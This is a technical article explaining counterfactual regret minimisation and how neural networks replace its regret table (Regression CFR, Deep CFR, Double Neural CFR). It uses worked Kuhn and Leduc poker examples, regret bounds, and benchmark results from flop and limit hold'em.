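# Combining deep reinforcement learning with regret minimisation to solve imperfect-information games

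## Games with private information and how regret minimisation solves them

In an imperfect-information game, players lack some information about the state, such as the opponent's cards. Poker is the usual research example, and negotiations, auctions and security problems share its structure. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the usual goal is a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run, even one who knows the strategy. The most successful way to compute one is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which plays the game against itself many times, keeps a running score of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and shifts its play towards the actions with high scores.

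The original form of CFR is tabular, meaning it stores a separate number for every action at every decision point, which limits the size of the games it can solve. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that the solution of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, takes up 11 terabytes. The no-limit game has over 10^160 decision points, too many for any table to store.

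Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error. It needs no table, because one network with a fixed number of parameters produces an output for any input, but on its own it has no general guarantee of reaching an unbeatable strategy when information is hidden. Hybrid methods replace all or part of CFR's table with a network and try to keep CFR's guarantee. Their advantages and drawbacks depend on which part of CFR the network replaces, so the tabular algorithm needs explaining first.

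### Information sets, equilibrium and exploitability

A game with private information can be represented as a tree. Each node is a history, which is the complete record of cards and actions so far, including hidden cards. At some nodes a player acts, at others a chance event occurs, such as the dealer turning a card, and each ending has a payoff. An information set is the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. If a poker player holds a Queen and does not know whether the opponent has a Jack or a King, both histories belong to the same information set, so the player must use the same action probabilities in both. The theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

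Evaluating a position in a game with private information requires considering the opponent's whole strategy, whereas a chess program can work out the best move from the current position alone. In poker, for example, the value of calling a bet depends on how often the opponent bets with weak hands.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Exploitability is how much a worst-case opponent can win against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. Write $v_i^*$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when both sides play an equilibrium, and let $\tau$ range over everything the opponent could do. The exploitability of player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ is then

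$$e(\sigma_i)=v_i^*-\min_{\tau}\,u_i(\sigma_i,\tau).$$

Exploitability is zero at equilibrium and positive otherwise. It is measured relative to equilibrium play because some games favour one seat. In Kuhn poker, a three-card toy game, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play, so that loss is not a flaw in the strategy. Some papers add the two players' exploitabilities and others average them, so published figures can differ by a factor of two for the same strategies. A strategy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily win the most, because equilibrium play gives up extra money that a player willing to take risks could win from a weak opponent.

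### Why ordinary self-play can go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors has hidden information in its simplest form, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A player who always plays rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so that strategy has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in this game. The same is true of every deterministic strategy. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability falls to 1/4. It reaches zero only when the player chooses each move a third of the time. A poker player who bets only with good hands has a similar but milder problem, because opponents can infer from a bet that the hand is good.

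A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, always playing the best response to its own latest version, goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence of best responses ever stops changing, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, but the sequence may never stop. Whether self-play converges depends on both the game and how the learner updates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises the game: self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, the naive best-response sequence can cycle even with perfect information.

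Smaller learning steps do not fix the problem. In an appendix, *NashDreamer* (2026) tests REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method (a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a strategy directly towards higher expected payoff), on rock-paper-scissors. The test used no neural network, so approximation error cannot explain the outcome. When the learner started exactly at the equilibrium, it always drifted away. A large entropy bonus, an extra reward for playing randomly, only slowed the drift. When both players started by always playing rock and the bonus was small, they kept doing so. Plain REINFORCE fails even in this simple game, but researchers have modified policy gradient methods so that they converge in games like it.

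### Counterfactual regret minimisation, step by step

CFR replaces "respond to the latest opponent" with "do well against the whole sequence of opponents so far". Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. Regret over $T$ iterations is the gap between what a player earned and what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents:

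$$R_i^T=\max_{s}\,\sum_{t\le T}u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}^t)\;-\;\sum_{t\le T}u_i(\sigma^t).$$

Here $s$ is the fixed strategy, $\sigma^t$ is the pair of strategies played on iteration $t$, and $\sigma_{-i}^t$ is the opponent's strategy in that pair. Computing the maximum directly would require comparing every possible strategy for the whole game, and their number grows exponentially. Zinkevich and colleagues split the regret into separate pieces, one per information set, that an algorithm can reduce independently.

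The split rests on reach probabilities. The chance of arriving at a history $h$ is the product of all action probabilities along the way, and it has two factors: $\pi_i(h)$, from player $i$'s own choices, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$, from the opponent's choices and the cards. The counterfactual value of action $a$ at information set $I$ uses only the second factor for the road to $I$:

$$v^{\sigma}(I,a)=\sum_{z}\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(z[I])\,\pi^{\sigma}(z[I]a\to z)\,u_i(z).$$

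The sum runs over all endings $z$ that pass through $I$ and then $a$, and $z[I]$ is the history in $I$ on the way to $z$. The value is called "counterfactual" because the formula leaves out player $i$'s own probability of reaching $I$, as if the player had steered towards $I$ on purpose. If that probability were included, every action at a decision the player's current strategy never reaches would have a value of zero, and the algorithm could not learn that going there was a good idea.

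The value of the information set under the current strategy is the weighted average $v^{\sigma}(I)=\sum_a\sigma(I,a)\,v^{\sigma}(I,a)$. Each iteration then consists of three calculations at every information set. The instantaneous regret compares an action with current play:

$$r^t(I,a)=v^{\sigma^t}(I,a)-v^{\sigma^t}(I).$$

The accumulated counterfactual regret adds these up, and this is the number in the table:

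$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^t(I,a).$$

Regret matching turns the table into the next strategy by playing each action in proportion to its positive accumulated regret:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^T(I,b),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, regret matching normally plays all actions with equal probability. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the strategy it produces, which partly explains why practitioners like it.

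Two theorems make this more than a heuristic. Regret matching keeps each information set's accumulated regret below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ the largest number of actions. And the regret of the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets. Together they give

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T},$$

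with $|\mathcal I_i|$ the number of information sets where player $i$ acts. Regret per iteration therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times the iterations.

The bound is very loose. Kuhn poker has six information sets per player, two actions at each and a payoff range of four chips, so the bound guarantees an average regret below a hundredth of a chip only after about 11.5 million iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion sampled iterations, each needing little computation, on a simplified hold'em with 57 million information sets. After that many iterations the general bound is still larger than the whole range of payoffs, but the resulting strategy was exploitable for only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game.

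### One update in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. Player one checks or bets one chip. If player one checks, player two can check or bet one chip. A player facing a bet folds or calls. The higher card wins at a showdown.

On the first iteration, both players choose every action with equal probability. At the information set where player two holds the Queen and faces a bet, player one has either the Jack or the King. Each of those deals has probability 1/6, and player one bets half the time, so each history has weight 1/12.

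Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King:

$$v(\text{call})=\tfrac{1}{12}(2)+\tfrac{1}{12}(-2)=0.$$

Folding loses the one-chip ante in both cases:

$$v(\text{fold})=\tfrac{1}{12}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{12}(-1)=-\tfrac16.$$

The current strategy calls and folds with equal probability and is worth −1/12. The regrets are therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Regret matching uses only positive regrets, so on the next iteration player two always calls with the Queen.

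These regrets are small partly because the opponent's and nature's moves lead to this situation with a probability of only 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Dividing the regrets by 1/6 gives +1/2 and −1/2. When player two holds a Queen and faces a bet, calling is therefore worth half a chip more than the current mixture, and folding half a chip less. This difference in value is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, write regret as advantage times reach probability and argue that advantages suit neural networks better. Reach probabilities shrink over a long game and differ by orders of magnitude between information sets, which makes raw regrets an awkward training target.

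The division makes no difference within one iteration, since it rescales both actions alike, but it matters over several. On iteration two, player one bets with every Jack and every King, so the reach probability rises to 1/3 and an advantage of −1 for folding is added to the table as a regret of −1/3. Unlike CFR, a method that simply adds up advantages gives rare and common visits equal weight.

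### Why the average strategy is the answer

At equilibrium, player two calls with the Queen one time in three. If player two always called with it, a player one who knew this would stop bluffing with the Jack and bet the King for value.

This correction happens over the next iterations. Under uniform play, betting the Jack has counterfactual value −1/6 and checking it −5/12, so the regrets are +1/8 and −1/8, and player one's second strategy bluffs with every Jack. By then player two calls with both the Queen and the King, so each bluff loses two chips, whereas checking and folding to any bet would have lost only one. The accumulated regrets become 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking, and the third strategy bluffs 3/8 of the time. The bluffing rate has gone from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8, while equilibrium allows anything from 0 to 1/3. Each strategy is a response to earlier ones and need not be good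 on its own.

The average strategy, the mixture of the strategies from all iterations, is the one with the guarantee. The proof is short, and it shows where the assumptions enter. Let $u$ be player one's payoff, with $x^t$ and $y^t$ the two players' strategies on iteration $t$ and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages. Player one's regret is the best fixed strategy's total payoff minus the payoff actually earned. Player two's regret is the payoff player one actually earned minus the least that a fixed strategy could have held player one to. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs actually earned cancel:

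$$\max_{x}u(x,\bar y)-\min_{y}u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_1^T+R_2^T}{T}.$$

The left side is the two players' combined exploitability. If both average regrets are below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

The cancellation requires one player's gain to be the other's loss, so both it and the theorem fail with three players or with payoffs that do not sum to a constant. Brown and Sandholm (2018) state in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* that CFR converges in general to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed alternative. This yields a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games the players' separate average strategies may form no equilibrium at all. Every guarantee for the hybrids built on CFR is likewise limited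 to two-player zero-sum games.

Averaging takes some care in a game with several moves. The right mixture is the one a player would produce by drawing an iteration at random before the hand and following that iteration's strategy to the end. At information set $I$, each strategy then counts in proportion to how often it would have got there:

$$\bar\sigma^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

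The full algorithm therefore keeps two numbers per action, the accumulated regret and this weighted sum. This is a nuisance with a table but an obstacle with a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their strategies.

The last strategy would be more convenient to use than the average, but it is not a reliable substitute. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021) showed in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* that CFR's last strategy diverges even on rock-paper-scissors. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested four popular regret matching variants on a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. After 100,000 iterations, three still had gaps of around 0.1 in payoffs that range from −4 to 3, while the fourth converged quickly. Results on real poker are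 also mixed, and in limit hold'em the last strategy of one fast variant did better than its average.

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, point out that the variant with the best record on most benchmarks can converge as slowly as 1/√T, even in a three-by-three game. They constructed a parameter-free alternative whose average strategy converges at 1/T. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, then proved that this algorithm's last strategy converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, where the players move once and simultaneously. If that also held in multi-step games with noisy, learned regrets, a hybrid could drop its averaging network. The proof assumes exact regrets, however, and for now hybrids have to approximate the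 average strategy.

### Sampling the tree

Plain CFR visits every node on every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues showed in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* that visiting only some of the nodes still gives the correct regrets on average if each sampled payoff is divided by the probability of sampling it.

External sampling tries every action for one player and samples one action at each decision for everyone else, including chance. In the Kuhn example, player two explores and faces a bet while holding the Queen. The opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. Calling does better than the current mixture by 3/2 against the Jack and worse by 1/2 against the King, so its mean advantage is 1/2, as worked out above. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that, in general, the sampled regrets at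 an information set are unbiased estimates of the advantages there, given that the traversal visits it. The reach probability determines how often traversals visit the set, so common situations supply more samples.

Outcome sampling follows a single play of the game. At the same decision it samples either a call or a fold, then divides the payoff by the probability of sampling that action to make up for the action it left out. With uniform play, the sampled regret for calling is −2 if player two called against the King, +2 if player two called against the Jack, and +1 after a fold against either. The mean is again 1/2, but the variance is 2.25, compared with 1 for external sampling, even though the two methods differ at only one decision in this game. Over a long game the divisions multiply. Lanctot and colleagues' regret bound for outcome sampling contains a factor 1/δ, where δ is the smallest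 probability with which the sampler selects any relevant ending, and δ becomes tiny in a deep tree. External sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than plain CFR.

Outcome sampling has faster iterations than plain CFR or external sampling, and it does not need a simulator. On a seven-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, Lanctot and colleagues measured 110 seconds per iteration for plain CFR, 150 milliseconds for external sampling and 150 microseconds for outcome sampling. External sampling has to return to the same decision and try each action, which requires a program that can restore any state of the game. Outcome sampling needs only the record of a play, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. It can even learn from hands played against an opponent whose strategy is unknown.

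### Giving later iterations more weight

Early strategies are poor, and plain CFR keeps their regrets in its running totals at full weight. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the effect with a single decision among three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first strategy is uniform and has an expected payoff of about −333,333, so the actions with payoffs of 0 and 1 each get a regret of about 333,333, with a difference of only 1 between them. The algorithm then plays these two actions almost equally, and each iteration moves their regrets apart by about 1. It takes 471,407 iterations for the best action to get all the probability.

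Linear CFR weights iteration $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average strategy. After $T$ iterations, the first one accounts for $2/(T^2+T)$ of the total weight instead of $1/T$, and the same example takes 970 iterations. The worst-case bound grows by a factor of only $2/\sqrt{3}$. Bad actions like the one in this example are common in no-limit poker, where a player can bet all their chips with a worthless hand.

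CFR+, an earlier improvement, resets negative regrets to zero after each iteration, so that an action can come back into play as soon as it starts doing well. Brown and Sandholm found that combining this reset with linear weighting worked worse than either technique alone in the games they tried. Discounted CFR, their gentler schedule with separate discounts for positive regrets, negative regrets and the average, beat CFR+ in every game they tested. Linear weighting has stayed popular in the neural methods because a training sample can be stored with its iteration number as a weight, whereas the reset depends on the previous total regret, which a store of old samples does not contain.

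### Shrinking the game, and what goes wrong

Sampling saves time, but the table still needs an entry for every information set. Before neural methods, researchers shrank the table through abstraction, which makes a smaller version of the game by merging similar situations or removing actions.

Card abstraction merges hands so that the solver has fewer situations to handle. For limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues ranked hands by a measure of winning chances, with a bonus for hands that could still improve a lot. They divided the hands into ten equal buckets in the first betting round, then split each bucket into ten again in every later round. This reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10^14 to 5.73 × 10^7. Action abstraction limits the bets the solver considers. A no-limit player may bet any number of chips, but the solver might consider only half the pot, the pot and all-in.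 When a real opponent bets some other amount, the program has to translate it to the nearest size in the abstraction, and from then on it plays with the wrong pot size.

A finer abstraction does not always give a better strategy in the real game, as researchers had hoped it would. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to solve exactly. The solution was exploitable for 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand when neither player could tell a Jack from a Queen in the first round, and for 359.9 when both players could tell all three ranks apart. In a no-limit version, exploitability rose from 238.0 with all-in as the only bet to 373.3 when both players could also make a pot-sized bet.

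A matrix game from the same paper shows how this happens. The row player has actions A and B, and in the abstract game the column player has only one action, against which A pays 8 and B pays 5. If the abstraction leaves out A, the row player plays B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If A is added, the row player switches to it for the 8, but the full game has another column action against which A pays 0. The added option lets the solver exploit an opponent weakness that exists only in the abstraction. Waugh and colleagues could prove that refinement helps when the opponent's side of the game is not abstracted, but in large poker games this usually takes too much computation. They also acknowledge that the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the annual computer poker competition each year. Finer abstractions therefore tended to win in practice, even though refinement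 isn't guaranteed to help in general.

A program can win matches and still be easy to exploit. The top three no-limit programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested leading programs from the competition against a simple opponent that uses no card abstraction and looks one action ahead. The programs lost several big blinds per hand, whereas folding every hand loses only 0.75. Their card abstraction caused more of the loss than the bet sizes they left out.

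The underlying problem is circular. Whether two hands may share a bucket depends on whether good players would treat them alike, which is known only once the game is solved. Brown and Sandholm's *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* describes the same problem for bets, where it is hard to know which actions to include without first solving the game, but solving the game is infeasible without first removing actions. Human experts made these judgements separately for each game.

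### Where a learned model can go, and what it would mean for it to generalise

A neural network also treats similar situations alike, but it learns which situations are similar during training. CFR has four natural places for such a network.

A neural network can replace the regret table, taking an information set as input and returning an estimated advantage for each action. Deep CFR, developed by Brown and colleagues, does this and uses a second network for the average strategy, trained on examples from the successive strategies. Other methods keep exact regrets but search only a few moves ahead of the current position. Where the search stops, a value network estimates the expected payoff from that point in the game. Its input has to be a public belief state (what all players can see, together with the probability of each possible private holding), because the visible cards and bets alone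 do not determine a value. Finally, a network can choose, in place of a human expert, which actions or card groupings a conventional solver works with.

Papers on these methods shift between three meanings of "generalise". The decision with the Queen in Kuhn poker can illustrate each.

The weakest form of generalisation is to unseen information sets of one game. Brown and colleagues' network for a shortened form of hold'em has 98,948 parameters, while the game has over a billion information sets, so the network must produce sensible advantages for hands that training never sampled. In Kuhn poker, for example, a network might be trained only on the Jack, which always folds to a bet, and the King, which always calls, and have to estimate how often to call with the Queen. Simple interpolation would suggest half the time, but the correct frequency is a third. Neighbouring hands are informative,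 but equilibrium strategies need not vary smoothly between them.

Generalisation to unseen belief states or subgames is harder to assess, since even one small game has infinitely many belief states. For example, a player holding the Queen should call when at least a quarter of player one's bets are made with the Jack, and fold otherwise. A value network has to be accurate on both sides of that threshold, for mixtures of hands that may arise only when an opponent plays strangely or when the solver is still far from equilibrium. Errors on these mixtures can distort a search's results even if the network is accurate on every belief state that good players produce.

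In its strongest sense, generalisation means handling changed games, such as those with a different stack size, deck or betting rule. Suppose the bet in Kuhn poker were half a chip rather than one. The Queen's equilibrium calling rate, which makes a bluff with the Jack break even, would rise from 1/3 to 3/5. A tabular solver can be rerun on the new game. A network trained on the one-chip game would still call a third of the time, because nothing in its training required it to represent the bet size.

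## Training a network to replace the regret table

The entries in a regret table share no information, so a tabular solver that has learned to play a pair of nines on one board must learn to play a pair of eights from scratch, even if both hands call for the same play. A network trained to predict regrets can apply what it learns from one hand to the other, and regret matching can use its predictions in place of the table's values.

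### Regression CFR

Waugh, Morrill and colleagues built the first solver of this kind in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) and tested it on Leduc poker. The Leduc deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a public card and a second round of betting follows. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

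Regression CFR represents each pair of information set and action with eight hand-made features. These include the chance of winning against a random hand, the rank of the public card, the size of the pot and the size of the bet the action would make. On every iteration, the program fits a regression tree to all the regrets collected so far. The tree splits the data on one feature at a time and predicts the average regret within each final group.

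Abstraction is a special case of Regression CFR, because a solver that puts two hands in one bucket is in effect using a model that predicts the same regret for both. An abstraction fixes its buckets in advance, whereas Regression CFR regroups hands on every iteration, using the regrets of the strategies played so far, so nobody has to know which hands are alike before solving the game.

In Leduc poker, each run improved at the same rate as exact CFR until it reached a plateau. Larger trees consistently plateaued at less exploitable strategies, whereas finer abstractions in the earlier Leduc experiments did not always reduce exploitability. One tree was about 2% smaller than a hand-made abstraction that distinguished all three ranks in the first round but afterwards recorded only whether the public card made a pair. The solution of that abstraction was sixteen times as exploitable as the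 tree's strategy.

These experiments did not test whether the regression tree generalises to unseen situations. Every iteration visited the whole game, and the features identified every situation uniquely, so the tree always had data on the situations it made predictions for. Visiting the whole game is impossible when the game is large, and Steinberger (2019) reports in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that a later attempt to combine Regression CFR with sampling failed.

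### One iteration of Deep CFR

Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, works without hand-made features or full traversals of the game tree. Its network takes the cards and the size of every bet so far as input and predicts the advantage of each action. It represents each card as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the rank, one for the suit and one for the individual card.

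Each iteration begins with K external-sampling traversals of the game for one player (10,000 in the main experiment, on a shortened game called flop hold'em). At each of the player's decisions, the current network predicts the advantages, and regret matching turns them into a strategy. Once the program has a value for every action, it subtracts the average value under the current strategy from each. It stores these sampled advantages with the information set and the iteration number.

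The memory holds up to 40 million of these samples per player. Once it is full, the program uses reservoir sampling, in which the nth sample enters with probability 40 million divided by n and replaces an entry chosen at random. Every sample collected so far is therefore equally likely to be in the memory, whichever iteration it came from.

The program then discards the player's old network and trains a new one from random weights. Training minimises the squared difference between the predictions $V$ and the sampled advantages $\tilde r$ in the memory:

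$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(I,t',\tilde r)}\Big[t'\sum_a\big(\tilde r(a)-V(I,a\mid\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and $t'$ is the iteration on which the sample entered the memory, so later samples get more weight, as in linear CFR. In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues trained each network for 4,000 steps on batches of 10,000 samples, which amounts to one pass through a full memory. The procedure would also work with other kinds of model. For example, *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) uses boosted decision trees.

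The new network determines the player's next strategy. If it predicts a positive advantage for at least one action, the player uses ordinary regret matching. If no predicted advantage is positive, the player takes the action with the highest prediction instead of playing all actions with equal probability.

The average strategy requires another memory and another network. While the program explores one player's actions, it also records the opponent's action probabilities at each of the opponent's decisions. The opponent follows its own current strategy in these traversals, so it reaches each of its information sets in proportion to its own probability of going there, which is the weight the average strategy needs. After the last iteration, a network learns to predict the recorded probabilities. Where the memory holds several strategies for one information set, the network learns their weighted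 mean. Deep CFR therefore averages the strategies rather than the parameters of different networks.

### Why an average can replace a sum

CFR's table contains sums of regrets, but a network trained on squared error learns the mean of its samples. The mean is sufficient because regret matching depends only on the ratios between the actions' regrets. If the traversals have visited an information set N times, the sum of the sampled advantages for each action is N times their mean. External sampling tries every action on every visit, so N is the same for all actions and cancels out.

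Taking the mean over all visits also restores the weighting by reach probability that individual advantages lack. In the Kuhn poker example, player two holds the Queen and faces a bet. Suppose the program makes 600 traversals per iteration and leaves out the linear weighting. On the first iteration about 100 traversals reach this decision, with average advantages of +1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. On the second iteration player one bets more often, so about 200 traversals reach it, with averages of 0 and −1. The mean over all 300 samples is 1/6 for calling and −5/6 for folding. CFR's table would hold regrets of 1/12 and −5/12, which are half as large but in the same ratio. Weighting the two iterations equally would change the ratio, giving means of 1/4 and −3/4.

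This reasoning assumes that the network can fit the mean separately at every information set. A small network cannot fit them all, and because most samples come from common situations, training favours accuracy there over accuracy in rare ones.

A network can also learn the accumulated regret directly. In *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained one network to track this sum and another to track the running total behind the average strategy. On each iteration $t$, the new regret network starts from the previous one's weights and learns to output the previous prediction plus the newly sampled regret. Because the sums keep growing, the program divides them by $\sqrt t$ to keep the training targets in a stable range.

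Double Neural CFR does not need to store old samples, but errors in one network's predictions carry over into the next network's training targets. If an iteration's traversals miss an information set, that iteration's data does not preserve the set's value. Brown and colleagues doubted that the approach was theoretically sound.

It nevertheless worked in a no-limit version of Leduc poker, reaching an exploitability of 0.02 after 1,000 iterations, about the same as its tabular counterpart. Networks with 1,048 and 2,608 parameters also converged in a game whose table needs over 10,000 numbers. In some runs, each iteration visited only 3% to 13% of the information sets. Li and colleagues cite these runs as evidence that the networks generalise to unseen information sets, but over 1,000 iterations such a run could visit most of the game many times. The runs show that the networks can retain and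 interpolate values between visits, which is easier than estimating values for situations they have never seen.

Xu and colleagues also build each running total from the previous network's prediction. They do this because most neural methods imitate only plain CFR. Their method can discount or reset a running total after each iteration, as the faster variants of CFR require.

### The regret bound, tried on Leduc poker

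Brown and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, player $p$'s average regret after $T$ iterations satisfies

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T}\le\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\Big)\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}+4\,|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}.$$

The first term is the tabular bound with an allowance for sampling, and it shrinks to zero as iterations increase. The second term does not shrink and depends on the excess loss $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$, which is the network's squared error on the stored samples minus that of the best possible function.

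Leduc poker is small enough to show how large this second term is. D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, give its size as 936 information sets, or 468 per player, with at most three actions at each. A player can lose the ante of one chip, two bets of two chips and two bets of four, so the most anyone can lose is 13 chips and the range of payoffs is 26. An excess loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of a chip, gives

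$$4\times468\times\sqrt{3\times26\times0.01}\approx1{,}650\text{ chips}.$$

The bound is therefore more than a hundred times the largest possible loss. It would fall below 13 chips only if the excess loss were less than about 0.0000006.

The proof also contains a slip. Brown and colleagues define the error at an information set as the distance between the network's prediction and the mean of the samples, but a later step treats this distance as already squared when relating it to the squared error. The mistake shows in the units, because excess loss is in squared chips and the second term of the bound therefore comes out in chips to the power 3/2 instead of chips. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality repairs the step and replaces $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ with $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ in the bound, which raises the Leduc figure to about 5,230 chips. Reducing the second term by a factor of ten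 then requires an excess loss 10,000 times smaller, compared with 100 times in the published version.

D'Orazio and colleagues derived a tighter bound for Regression CFR and expect it to lead to a tighter one for Deep CFR. But if the estimated average regrets at each Leduc information set were off by a total of 0.1 chips, their bound would still allow a long-run average regret of about 750 chips.

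The theorem shows that approximation errors cannot build up without limit during training, and that average regret goes to zero if both the excess loss and the sampling error do. Waugh and colleagues had proved a similar result for Regression CFR, and they compare the constant term that remains to the loss from a coarse abstraction. The theorem does not give a useful figure for how exploitable a trained strategy is, or show that gradient descent will make the excess loss small.

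The proof also leaves out parts of the algorithm that Brown and colleagues ran. It assumes that the memory never fills up, but the memory did fill up in flop hold'em. It doesn't cover the linear weighting, and any error in the final average-strategy network is in addition to the regret it bounds.

The theorem also does not depend on generalisation. A lookup table that held the mean of the stored samples at each information set would have an excess loss of zero. The first term covers unvisited information sets, but in a large game it becomes small only after an enormous number of iterations. Flop hold'em has roughly half a billion information sets per player, so the term would fall below the range of payoffs only after nearly 10^18 iterations, whereas Deep CFR typically runs for a few hundred. If Deep CFR performs well in such a game, the reason has to be something the theorem leaves out,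 such as similarities between situations that the network can learn.

### Flop hold'em and limit hold'em

Brown and colleagues mainly tested on flop hold'em, where the network's 98,948 parameters had to cover over a billion information sets. The two players' memories could hold 80 million samples in total, so at any time more than 90% of the information sets had no sample in memory. The network could play reasonably in those sets only by generalising from others.

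Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game), summed over both players. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method in which networks learn to respond to the opponent's average strategy, reached 47 in Brown and colleagues' own implementation. This was its best result across a range of settings, using the same network design as Deep CFR. Five runs of Deep CFR had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g after 450 iterations, so random variation between its runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

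Deep CFR ended with about the same exploitability as a tabular solution that used abstraction, sorting the game's decisions into 3.6 million clusters based on expert features. Deep CFR visited far fewer nodes of the game, but counting nodes leaves out the time spent training and running the networks, which a tabular solver does not need. Most of the computing time went into gradient steps. Deep CFR's clearest advantage was that it did not need hand-designed clusters.

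For full limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues reported only match results, which do not show how exploitable Deep CFR was. It beat neural fictitious self-play by 43 mbb/g and an abstraction with 3.3 million buckets by 6. It lost by 6 to an abstraction with 33 million buckets and by 11 to one with 330 million, each with a margin of error of 2. In 2007, a program with an abstraction about as large as the biggest of these beat human professionals by about 52 mbb/g. A small network therefore came close to a very large table built with expert knowledge.

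These results are from 2019, when limit hold'em was already essentially solved. They showed that a network could replace the regret table in a large game, which earlier work had shown only for small games.

### Which design choices mattered

Brown and colleagues also tested Deep CFR in flop hold'em by changing one component at a time. When they kept training the same network from one iteration to the next, the final exploitability was about 50% higher than when they trained a new one from scratch each time. They suspect that a single network gets stuck in poor solutions because the training target keeps changing. Continued training can work, however. Double Neural CFR relies on it, and Steinberger used it in Leduc poker after the first iterations.

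Replacing the rule for negative advantages with uniform play also raised the final exploitability by about 50%. A plausible explanation is that, during training, the average advantages of good actions approach zero while those of bad actions stay clearly negative. Suppose the true values for three actions are 0.01, −2 and −3, and the network predicts −0.02, −2 and −3. The small error in the first value makes every prediction negative, so the uniform rule plays the two bad actions two-thirds of the time. Choosing the action with the highest prediction avoids this, and the theorem allows any rule when all predictions are negative.

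Regret matching is sensitive to approximation because it ignores the size of negative regrets and cuts off sharply at zero. D'Orazio and colleagues compared it with a softmax rule, which gives every action some probability and reacts smoothly to changes in the estimates. They used simple linear models with exact average strategies to keep out other sources of error. In Leduc poker, softmax led to lower exploitability when the models were moderately inaccurate, and regret matching did better when they were accurate, so the best rule for a table is not always the best for a learned model.

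When a sliding window, which keeps only the latest samples, replaced reservoir sampling, exploitability fell normally until the memory was full and then began to rise, even when the window covered many iterations. Once the window drops the early iterations, the player responds only to recent opponents, which brings back some of the cycling of ordinary self-play. With a reservoir, exploitability kept falling after the memory filled.

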